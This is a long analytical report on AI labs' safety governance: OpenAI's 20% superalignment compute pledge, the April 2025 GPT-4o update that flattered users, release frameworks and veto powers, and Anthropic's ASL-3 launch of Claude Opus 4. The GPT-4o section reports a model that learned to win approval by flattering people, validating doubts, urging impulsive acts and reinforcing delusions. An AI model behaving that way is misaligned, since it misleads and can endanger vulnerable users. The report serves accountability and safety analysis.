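Leike and his co-leader, Ilya Sutskever, planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human and have many copies of it do most of the remaining work. Researchers would use AI to help people judge the work of other AI systems, and would automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of problems inside the model. They would also deliberately train misaligned models to see whether their tests detected the misalignment.

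The plan needed few people but a lot of computing power. Leike told Filan that the team had about 20 members, might have 30 by the end of the year, and wanted to "turn compute into alignment" ("compute" means computing power). He said OpenAI had picked 20% because it was large enough to show that the company was serious. A much larger share could have led people to ask whether OpenAI was still able to train leading models, so the number was a compromise with the main business from the start.

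### What the pledge committed OpenAI to

OpenAI worded the pledge in two ways in its announcement. In the opening lines, it wrote that it was starting a new team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we’ve secured to date to this effort". Further down, it wrote that the 20% would go towards "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" "over the next four years", and that it expected many teams to contribute.

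Leike told Wiblin, who interviewed him that summer for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that the 20% was for the problem, "not necessarily for this particular team", though many readers took it to be the new team's budget. He said another group might take a method his team had developed and use most of the chips to run it at scale. Leike gave this broader reading before there was any dispute, so OpenAI did not invent it afterwards to excuse itself.

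Leike also explained that "secured" covered all the computing power OpenAI could use at the time plus all it had ordered. Nobody explained the timing. Researchers use chips by the hour, so a percentage of the chips means little without a length of time. The promise could have meant a fifth of the July 2023 stock for all four years. It could also have meant one year's use of that fifth spread over four years, an average of 5% of the stock. Or it could have let OpenAI provide almost nothing at first and nearly all of it at the end.

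The table is an illustration, not an estimate of what OpenAI spent. It assumes the company's total computing power triples every year and shows the pledge as a share of that growing total.

| How OpenAI provides the computing power | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the 2023 stock, for all four years | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| 5% of the 2023 stock each year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
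| 1% of the 2023 stock for three years, then 17% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

If a company's computing power triples each year, a fifth of the original amount is only about 2% of the total after two years. By waiting, the company can therefore keep such a promise with a smaller share of its computing power.

OpenAI's computing power roughly tripled each year from 2023 to 2025, measured by the electricity it needs. The company's finance chief, Friar (2026), reported in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that it needed 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 figure is 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2% of the 2025 figure. Newer chips also do more work with the same electricity, and the research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's actual computing power grows around fourfold a year. At that rate, the fifth would shrink to 1.25% of the total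 in two years.

These calculations probably understate the pledge, because Friar's figures don't appear to include chips on order. If counting those orders tripled the July 2023 base, the pledge would equal about 6% of OpenAI's 2025 capacity. Outsiders don't know how large the orders were.

### What the team got

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, Fortune, May 2024) reported that the team had never received anything close to a fifth of OpenAI's 2023 computing power. Kahn cited about six people familiar with the team's work. The team got its chips through the company's ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could request extra "flex" compute between reviews, but the sources said leaders routinely refused the team's requests.

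Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, relayed the refusals. Mira Murati, who says she insisted on GPT-4 Turbo's safety review, was among those who decided to refuse. An executive can evidently protect a safety review and still turn down a research team's request for chips.

Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some may have been team members with a grievance. But Leike publicly backed their account when he resigned that month, writing that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and was sometimes "struggling for compute". Neither OpenAI nor the two executives responded to Kahn's requests for comment.

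In April 2026, according to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported that the team had received around 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, on its oldest hardware. The New Yorker may have spoken to some of the same people as Kahn, so the two reports may not be independent.

The reported percentages don't show whether OpenAI broke its promise. If OpenAI was supposed to provide the computing power at an even 5% a year, the 1% to 2% reported by The New Yorker was well short. But one of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team which schedule applied, and gave as one possibility "1% or 2% for the first three years", with the bulk in the fourth. The New Yorker's figure matches that schedule. The figure could also be a share of either OpenAI's 2023 computing power or a growing total. If the total had tripled, 2% of it would equal 6% of the 2023 amount. On the most lenient reading of the promise,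 OpenAI has until July 2027 to fulfill it.

Low use of computing power early on would not have been a sign of bad faith, because a team of 20 or 30 people could not sensibly have used a fifth of OpenAI's chips in its first months. Leike had said in 2023 that the team might need much less and was still working out how to use the computing power wisely. The refusals are better evidence, because leaders turned down the team's requests for more while it was still far below 20%. Leike had told Wiblin he was "pretty confident" that a good plan would win the researchers more computing power even after they had used up the 20%.

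OpenAI could fairly say that it refused the requests because the whole company was short of chips, not because it was hostile to safety. It had warned at GPT-4's launch that capacity would be tight, and Friar writes that more computing power would have brought in customers and revenue faster. But a shortage is a poor defence of how OpenAI handled the pledge, because reserving chips for safety research only matters when others want to use them too.

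One source said the team had lacked chips from the outset. Five told Kahn that the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman and then stopped working at the company. Several sources said that Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments over its share of computing power. If they are right, that share depended more on his influence than on OpenAI's published promise.

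In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but a source said a lack of chips had held back its more ambitious ideas. Nobody can know whether those ideas would have worked, or whether better ways of measuring alignment would have led OpenAI to change a later release.

### How OpenAI restated the pledge

Four days after Leike's public criticism, OpenAI published an update on its safety practices and wrote that this work "has always happened across OpenAI". In July 2024, five senators sent the company a letter asking whether it would honour its 20% commitment. They asked what steps it was taking if so, and what percentage it was actually providing if not (U.S. Senate, 2024).

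Jason Kwon, by then chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI would keep its promise. NDTV also quoted a post in which Altman said OpenAI was committed to "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company". The senators had requested the actual percentage only if OpenAI would not keep the promise, so OpenAI could leave it out of its reply.

Altman's version of the promise left out the words "secured to date". Read literally, it would have required about 0.38 gigawatts in 2025, almost twice OpenAI's entire capacity in 2023. He probably didn't mean that, since he introduced the line as a repetition of what OpenAI had said the previous July.

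He also changed the stated purpose of the computing power from superintelligence alignment to "safety efforts", a much wider category. In the 2023 announcement, OpenAI had said the new team's work was in addition to its existing work on making models like ChatGPT safer and preventing misuse. If filters and misuse monitoring now count towards the 20%, OpenAI could reach it without doing any more research on superintelligence. OpenAI was right that it had never reserved the chips for a single team, but the 2023 pledge did not cover safety work in general.

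### Where the people and the work went

OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was integrating the group "more deeply across its research efforts", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist’s Exit* (2024). The company reassigned the remaining members, about 25 people. It named another co-founder, John Schulman, scientific lead for alignment, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Dissolves ‘Superalignment Team,’ Distributes AI Safety Efforts Across Organization*. By the following February, Schulman had also left.

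The reorganisation may have moved safety work closer to launches. According to Kahn, the reply to Leike from Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical work for future ones. Someone who cares mainly about the next release could reasonably prefer that emphasis.

In *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes took seriously the case for breaking up a separate safety team, while granting that critics had good reason to be sceptical. Leike had told Filan that one reason to work at OpenAI was that it was easier to collaborate closely with other teams there, and that his researchers would know they were useful if their methods helped align GPT-5. Researchers spread among the people who train models may find collaboration easier still. But they no longer have a leader who can demand chips for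 them, and outsiders no longer have a team budget to compare with the pledge.

Reassignment also didn't keep everyone at OpenAI. In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that nearly half of the staff who had once worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left by August 2024. Kokotajlo had himself quit because he no longer trusted OpenAI's leaders.

Miles Brundage, who had helped plan GPT-2's staged release, resigned that October. OpenAI then disbanded his team, which worked on how ready the company and the world were for AI as capable as people, and reassigned its members. The disputed report that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team appeared in August 2026. OpenAI still employed people on safety after each change, so counting closed teams exaggerates the loss. But these changes do suggest that a safety team at OpenAI can't count on lasting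 long enough to complete a four-year plan.

When the New Yorker's reporters asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, which aims to prevent AI from destroying humanity, an OpenAI representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing," according to Tech Brew. A reply from one confused representative is weak evidence about a research programme. Altman was also vague, telling the magazine that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

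### What a checkable pledge would need

Outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI kept either version of its promise. Friar's figures gave a rough total two and a half years after the announcement, but they break down computing power by year, not by purpose. For outsiders to check the pledge, OpenAI would have to publish the size of the 2023 base, including orders, how much of the pledge was due each year, and which work counts toward it. It would also have to report the chips it offered separately from the chips researchers used, because a team can fall short of its share either because its requests were refused or because it lacked good experiments to run.

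Someone independent would then need to see the internal allocation records. The assessors now embedded at OpenAI and Anthropic seem best placed to do this, if the companies let them examine budgets as well as models. Outsiders have no way to test how many chips a research team requested, so this promise is harder to verify than one about safeguards, which they can check by attacking a released model to see whether its filters hold.

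## Why did OpenAI ship a flattering version of GPT-4o that testers doubted?

In April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o even though the people deciding on the launch knew that some of the company's expert testers thought the model felt wrong. OpenAI withdrew it within days. It called the release "the wrong call" in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the second and fuller of its two accounts of the decision.

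The model's fault was sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. When one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI was more worried about other effects, writing that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

### What OpenAI changed in training

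OpenAI regularly updates the models in ChatGPT with new post-training. Engineers test many small changes separately, then combine the promising ones. The training grades each answer using several reward signals, such as whether it is correct, safe and likely to please users, so the model's behaviour depends on how much weight each signal gets.

The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

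Changes that look harmless separately can together make a model favor flattery, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 20% of the total, the frank answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.66. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.64. Starting from zero, two changes that each added 20 percentage points to the weight of user ratings would therefore pass when tested separately, but the flattering answer would score higher when they were combined.

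OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, explained more simply that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Neither account includes an experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

### What OpenAI knew before the release

OpenAI had results from four kinds of checks:

| Check | Result for the April update | Role in the decision |
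|---|---|---|
| Prepared tests of maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good | Counted in favour |
| Safety tests, mostly of harm by malicious users | Among the best of the candidate versions | Could have blocked the launch |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users liked it | Persuaded OpenAI to launch |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some thought it felt "slightly off" | OpenAI considered it and launched anyway |

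*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had narrowed many candidate versions down to a handful and tested those on some users. Users preferred the answers from one version, which employees called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees.

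HH then went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, for what OpenAI calls a "vibe check". One member told the reporters that the team thought HH felt off. The model was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language.

The two accounts differ on how specific this objection was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But three employees told the reporters that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team kept that discussion separate from its formal feedback, and OpenAI says it had been discussing the risk for a while. If the employees are right, the team had already identified the problem, and OpenAI's leaders overrode a more specific objection than the company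 described.

OpenAI did not mention the testers' doubts in its first account. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called that account "paper thin" in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*.

The testers were not safety staff in the narrow sense. OpenAI describes them as experienced model designers, and the Model Behavior team had helped make ChatGPT warmer over the years. However, they were checking for behavior that OpenAI explicitly discourages in its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The staff who ran the safety tests had no launch test for sycophancy, and neither account describes them opposing the release.

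### Why user approval outweighed the doubt

OpenAI described the decision as a choice between "the subjective flags of the expert testers" and good results from tests and users. Going with the good results was understandable, because every update probably has a tone that someone dislikes, and a company that held back every update for that reason would release very few. OpenAI could also reverse this update quickly, which it could not do after releasing a model's weights.

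But the user trial could not settle the testers' doubt, because it measured approval and people tend to approve of flattery. OpenAI had also trained the model partly on users' ratings, then judged the result partly by users' ratings. If the model had learned to win approval by flattering people, that flattery would have improved its results in the trial.

The number of people who came back was a poor measure of benefit too. It had become important to OpenAI by April, when Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update. The previous autumn, OpenAI had worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on a month-long study of 981 people, in which those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Unhappy people may use chatbots more, so heavy use may not have caused these outcomes. But the results gave OpenAI a reason not to treat frequent use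 as proof that a version was good for people.

A small trial is also likely to miss rare harm. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In a hypothetical trial of 10,000 people, that would be about seven. Even if the new version affected all seven badly, the average rating would hardly change.

OpenAI could have had a test for sycophancy, since its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that work part of its launch review. Leaders had another warning in March, when Altman and others received many emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it.

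In an earlier dispute at OpenAI, a policy researcher backed up her concern with tests. In 2020, Gretchen Krueger was alarmed that emotionally vulnerable people were relying on OpenAI's technology, including through Replika, an app for creating chatbot friends. She asked the model about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. This gave her examples that colleagues could examine. Staff argued about AI companions in memos and on Slack. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its tools for adult content. It is unclear how much Krueger's tests contributed to either outcome.

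The people who doubted HH could have done something similar by writing a few hundred prompts containing bad plans or false beliefs, then counting how often HH and the previous version endorsed them. That would probably have taken days, and it would have given leaders a number to consider alongside the approval ratings. OpenAI's leaders could also have asked for such a test and delayed their decision until it was done, instead of launching at once or withholding the update indefinitely.

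### The withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Altman announced that it had improved "both intelligence and personality". Users complained right away, and by Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

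That previous version, which employees called GG, was also too sycophantic. OpenAI had released it in late March, and Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not return to an even earlier version because it would have lost GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

By the time of this second launch decision, OpenAI's leaders knew about the fault. They removed the worst version but accepted a milder form of the same behaviour in exchange for better performance. OpenAI also adjusted the restored model's system prompt, but it later acknowledged in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that such instructions have less effect than changes to post-training.

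### Harm from the update and from GPT-4o in general

HH was available for only about five days, so it could have caused only a small part of the harm that people attribute to GPT-4o. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The reporters don't tie any of these cases to HH, and some began before its release. Mowshowitz thought the update had made an existing pattern of reinforcing delusions much worse.

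Adam Raine, the teenager whose parents are suing OpenAI, died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before OpenAI released HH, so his death can't be evidence of harm from that update. It may be relevant to GG, which OpenAI had released shortly before he died. The suit was heading for a jury in July 2026, according to Digitalic's *Sycophancy* (2026).

Seven lawsuits filed in November 2025 allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was excessively sycophantic and manipulative, according to *Remember Who Did What*, a Japanese log of corporate incidents that cites the Associated Press. That allegation concerns the original launch in May 2024, which followed the week of final testing that staff complained about. The doubts about HH came almost a year later, so they aren't evidence that anyone warned about sycophancy before the first release.

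Newer lawsuits are even broader. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents families suing OpenAI, announced three more, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* reports another family's allegation that ChatGPT helped their daughter stop taking her epilepsy medication before she died. No court has yet tested that claim.

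### Whether OpenAI changed how it launches models

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, based on testers' judgement or indirect measurements, even when user trials looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch review, let volunteers try some versions early and publish the known limitations of small updates. Under the first promise, testers' doubts about HH, the flattering version of GPT-4o, could have been enough to stop its release.

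OpenAI did start scoring answers for sycophancy, and it used the scores as a reward signal in training GPT-5, released that August. On a prepared test where lower scores mean less sycophancy, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's fast model scored 0.052. In early trials with real users, sycophantic answers were 69% less common for free users and 75% for paying ones.

These figures may somewhat overstate GPT-5's improvement if OpenAI used similar graders for training and testing, because a model can learn to satisfy a particular grader. But a Stanford psychiatrist whose team compared the two models also told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems, though it could not pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. The sycophancy test clearly helped change a model, but it is less clear whether a bad score would have stopped a launch, since OpenAI published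 no score that GPT-5 had to reach.

Commercial pressure continued in October 2025, when Turley told staff that the safer ChatGPT was not connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange". The goal, given in an accompanying memo, was to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year. That month, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* that it was adding emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for future models.

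OpenAI has kept reporting those tests. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) gives results from simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, but has no section on sycophancy. OpenAI may still test for it privately. The published tests are a partial substitute for a sycophancy test, because they measure whether an answer breaks OpenAI's policies, and a chatbot can praise a terrible business plan without breaking any. Mowshowitz criticised this focus on policy violations in *GPT 5.5*.

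The clearest evidence that behaviour tests can block a model concerns risks other than flattery. *Safety overview GPT‑6 Astra* describes an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before OpenAI staff can use it internally. In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026).

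A launch in August 2026 is a closer comparison for ChatGPT's treatment of vulnerable users. OpenAI reported in *GPT-5.6* (2026) that the new default model for paying users had done significantly worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm. The share of messages that violated policy rose from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI released the model anyway, explaining that trials with real users had shown no increase in undesirable responses. It said it would investigate why the results differed.

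OpenAI had better grounds for this decision than for releasing HH. It checked for bad answers as well as approval in its user trials, the simulated conversations were deliberately difficult, and the new model still did better than the version from May, which had scored 85.2%. But conversations about self-harm make up a small share of ChatGPT's use, so a trial can easily miss an increase in bad answers. Unlike the people who doubted HH, staff who worried about this model had a statistically significant result to support them, but OpenAI still gave more weight to the trial with users.

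## Do written safety rules let staff hold back a release?

The testers who doubted the flattering version of GPT-4o had no written rule to support them. Companies have written rules for the most dangerous abilities, which set in advance which test results require safeguards or a delay. These rules have changed how at least one model was released. But under them, most safety staff can only report or recommend, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has disclosed any use of a veto.

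### From a test result to a launch at OpenAI

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", for each of three risks: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. In biology, a model is High if it could meaningfully help a novice make a known threat. It is Critical if it could help an expert create a highly dangerous new one, or carry out the whole process without a person. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs safeguards during development, and must halt development until it has specified them. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level.

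Suppose evaluators find that a new model is unusually good at fixing failed laboratory experiments. They put the finding in a Capabilities Report, along with scores from automated tests. A model that reaches the preset score on a test may have crossed a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group then decides whether it has, or asks for evidence that takes longer to gather, such as expert red teaming or laboratory studies.

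If the model crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report on how the harm could happen, how well each protection works and how much risk would remain. The group then makes its recommendation, which OpenAI wants to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. He can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster" a launch. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who has the last word within the group. So a member who keeps recommending delays can be reappointed only by the executives who wanted those launches. The framework doesn't name the members, but in April 2025 a spokesperson said that an employee named Agarwal had been leading the group, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official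 Steps Down Abruptly*.

OpenAI does promise to document the group's decisions and reasoning. Employees can request a summary of the test results and the recommendation, except for highly sensitive material, so an executive who rejects the advice knows that colleagues may read it. Google's reviewers had no such protection in 2023, if their director did remove their recommendation against releasing Bard.

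The framework applies only to extreme dangers. OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, so a flattering chatbot doesn't qualify. In the 2025 version, OpenAI also dropped persuasion, the one category in which GPT-4o had scored above "low". It said it would handle that risk through usage rules and monitoring instead.

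OpenAI's Preparedness Framework leaves a lot to judgement, even for extreme dangers. A critique titled *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the framework "isn’t much of a commitment", partly because it specifies little about the level of assurance OpenAI needs. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the people who want to launch make the final decision on what is sufficient.

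### The OpenAI board committee's power to halt a release

OpenAI's directors can overrule the chief executive, Sam Altman. In September 2024 OpenAI made the board's Safety and Security Committee independent of management, with Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair. Altman left the committee, and company leaders brief its members on safety tests before major releases.

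A year later, the committee's powers became a condition of OpenAI's reorganisation. OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, controlled by its nonprofit. The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to object if, among other conditions, the committee could require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The committee can halt a release even when the model meets every threshold for release. It could therefore stop a model for a fault that the Preparedness Framework doesn't cover, such as the flattery that testers partly noticed in GPT-4o.

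The agreement that the California Attorney General (2025) signed has more detail:

- The for-profit company must give the committee "an effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security.
- Committee members must consider only OpenAI's mission in these decisions, and may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
- OpenAI must warn the attorney general before any material change to the committee's authority.
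- A San Francisco court settles disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

It is less clear how the approval right works in practice. The directors can stop a major release by doing nothing if every one needs the committee's approval, but if they can only step in after leadership has decided, they have to learn about a problem in time and then act. OpenAI's framework describes the second arrangement: the committee "can review decisions" and the board may reverse them. Kolter told O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel may have one of the most important roles…*, that the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met", while the agreement uses the stronger word "require".

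The directors are also less separate from the business than the arrangement suggests. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* reports that Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee, pointed out that the nonprofit and for-profit boards were identical except for Kolter. The other three committee members therefore also helped govern the for-profit company. Both states required OpenAI to have, within a year, a second director who served only the nonprofit.

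The committee also depends heavily on what management tells it. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy nonprofit Encode and a frequent critic of OpenAI, told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff, but that the commitments might turn out to be "words on paper". In Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), a group of critics similarly called the outcome a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first proposal but still contrary to its charitable mission.

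Neither state's conditions give employees a right to present a case to the committee. An evaluator whose recommendation Altman rejected would have to rely on the directors asking about it, or use the company's procedure for raising concerns.

### Who can refuse at Anthropic

At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer decides on releases together with the chief executive. OpenAI's framework has no equivalent officer. Anthropic has given the role to co-founders rather than ordinary safety staff. In October 2024 Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, took it over from Sam McCandlish.

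A co-founder is much harder to ignore or dismiss than a team leader, but is also less independent of the company's strategy, having helped choose it and having a stake in the result. An Anthropic evaluator without that rank has much the same formal powers as one at OpenAI. Both can report a finding and argue about it.

Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust have a narrower role than OpenAI's committee, because a release needs their approval only when the case for it relies heavily on marginal risk. An extra check is sensible there, since a company in a race will be tempted to argue that its rivals' models are already about as dangerous. The trust can also choose directors, but replacing a board would take too long to stop a particular model.

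### Whether anyone has used a veto

Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether his committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential. Anthropic has not reported any case of its Responsible Scaling Officer refusing to approve a model. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that when OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, the public explanation came from Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems. This makes it more likely that management made the decision than that the directors imposed it, though the directors may have been involved privately.

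An unused veto can still affect decisions, because executives may fix or drop a model that they expect the directors to reject. A veto can also go unused because nobody would dare use it. Outsiders can't easily tell which is the case. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning when it deploys a major model, but a model that it never deploys may not get a system card. The committee could help by publishing each year how many releases it reviewed and how many it delayed or changed, which would reveal almost nothing useful to competitors.

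### Stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Claude Opus 4 is the clearest case of a written rule affecting a release in 2025. Anthropic's policy at the time defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with stricter protections than the one below. It required ASL-3 protections for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

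Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 on 22 May 2025, the first time it had used that level. It had ruled out the need for ASL-3 for every earlier model but could not do so for Opus 4, though it had not concluded that the model was dangerous enough to require it. In one of its trials, people using Opus 4 wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon that scored about 2.5 times as high as those of people who had only the internet.

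The decision restricted what users could get from the model and tightened its security. Classifiers checked conversations in real time and blocked a narrow range of answers about weapons. Anthropic also paid outsiders to find jailbreaks, required two people to authorise access to the model's weights, and limited how fast data could leave the systems that stored them. It did not announce any delay to the model's release.

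Companies add safeguards for many reasons, but a comparison with Claude Sonnet 4 helps isolate the role of testing. Anthropic released this smaller model on the same day, under the older and weaker ASL-2. Both models faced the same competitors, and the main relevant difference between them was how they did in the tests, so the evaluators' results probably determined which model got the extra protection. Anthropic had already been preparing its ASL-3 measures for months, and the evaluators' results determined when it had to start using them.

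The rule also made the evaluators' job easier, because they only had to report that they could not show Opus 4 was safe enough for the weaker protections. They didn't need to demonstrate that it could help a terrorist, which they could hardly test directly. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, describes a similar practice of treating a model as over a threshold when the company can't rule out that it is.

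However, Anthropic had loosened one of the ASL-3 requirements about a week before the launch. The standard no longer required the company to prevent theft of the model's weights by some employees with access to the systems that process them. Anthropic said the change defined the threats covered by ASL-3 more precisely. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, criticised the company for weakening the standard just before having to meet it.

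There is a reasonable case for the new wording, because it is very difficult to protect a model from engineers who need to work with it, and the new standard was still stricter than ASL-2. But if Anthropic could not have met the old standard by 22 May, its own policy required it to delay Opus 4 or release a less capable version, and the edit removed that obligation. Outsiders don't know whether Anthropic could have met the old standard in time. A rule gives staff much less power to hold back a launch if the company can change it in the final week.

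### The delay to OpenAI's open-weight model

OpenAI postponed gpt-oss, its open-weight model, twice in the summer of 2025, but only the second delay was for safety. In June, Altman moved the release from that month to later in the summer, saying the research team had made an unexpected discovery. On 11 July, with the launch planned for the following week, he announced another delay to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. OpenAI released the model on 5 August, about three weeks later than planned.

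Altman's reason was that OpenAI could not take the weights back after publishing them. Anyone who downloads a model can train it further and remove its refusals. The Preparedness Framework therefore treats publishing weights as a change that can require new tests, and recommends fine-tuning the model during those tests to approximate what an attacker could do.

OpenAI trained versions of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, then checked whether they reached the High threshold. The Safety Advisory Group concluded that even these versions did not. OpenAI recorded which recommendations from its outside assessors it adopted and explained why it rejected the others.

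There is no public evidence that the delay changed the model that people downloaded. OpenAI has not published a list of the tests it ran after 11 July or said whether safety staff asked for the delay. Still, the company put off an announced release to do more testing, which it did not do for GPT-4o's text version.

### Releases with late or missing reports

In spring 2025, two companies released models without the safety reports that outsiders expected. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers on 14 April and did not publish a system card. It explained that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, meaning one at the leading edge of what AI can do.

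OpenAI published the new Preparedness Framework the next day. It applies to every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release externally, and to smaller updates if their capabilities prove unexpectedly strong. OpenAI's explanation is fairly plausible, because it released the more capable o3 with a system card that same week. But the company itself decides what counts as a frontier model, and its Safety Advisory Group settles ambiguous cases. A product team that gets a model classified as an ordinary update avoids most of the procedure.

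Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March and published a short model card about three weeks later. Google explained that the first version was an experimental release, although the public could already use it. Google had tested the model before launch, but because the model card came late, outside experts could not point out a gap in those tests until people had been using the model for weeks. A report due on launch day also gives staff a practical reason to ask for more time, which they lose if the company can publish later.

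### OpenAI's clause about rivals

The same April 2025 update let OpenAI relax its safeguards in response to competitors. Fortune reported that the company might now release a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model above "medium" risk.

The clause lets OpenAI lower its own requirements only after it has rigorously confirmed that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. Even then, the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI reasons that once a dangerous and poorly protected model is available, restricting a second one prevents less harm.

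That reasoning is sound for a single release, but a standard that depends on the least careful competitor can become very weak. If a rival has no safeguards, even weak ones count as "more protective". The requirement to make a public announcement is a real check, because outsiders would at least know that OpenAI had used the clause.

When the Safety Advisory Group judges ordinary safeguards, it already considers the risk from other companies' models, and the framework does not require a public announcement for that. Competitors' conduct can therefore influence a recommendation without anyone invoking the clause. This part of the framework gets less attention than the clause but may matter more.

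The change to the "medium" rule was smaller than it sounds. Under the old rule, OpenAI could release a more dangerous model if safeguards brought its score back down to medium. Under the new rule, it can release a model rated High only if safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. OpenAI argued that rerunning capability tests with safeguards switched on was a flawed way to judge the safeguards, and that it should assess each one separately. The new approach is probably a better test of safety, but it replaced a score that staff could cite with an overall judgement that leadership can more easily dispute.

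### The end of Anthropic's promise to pause

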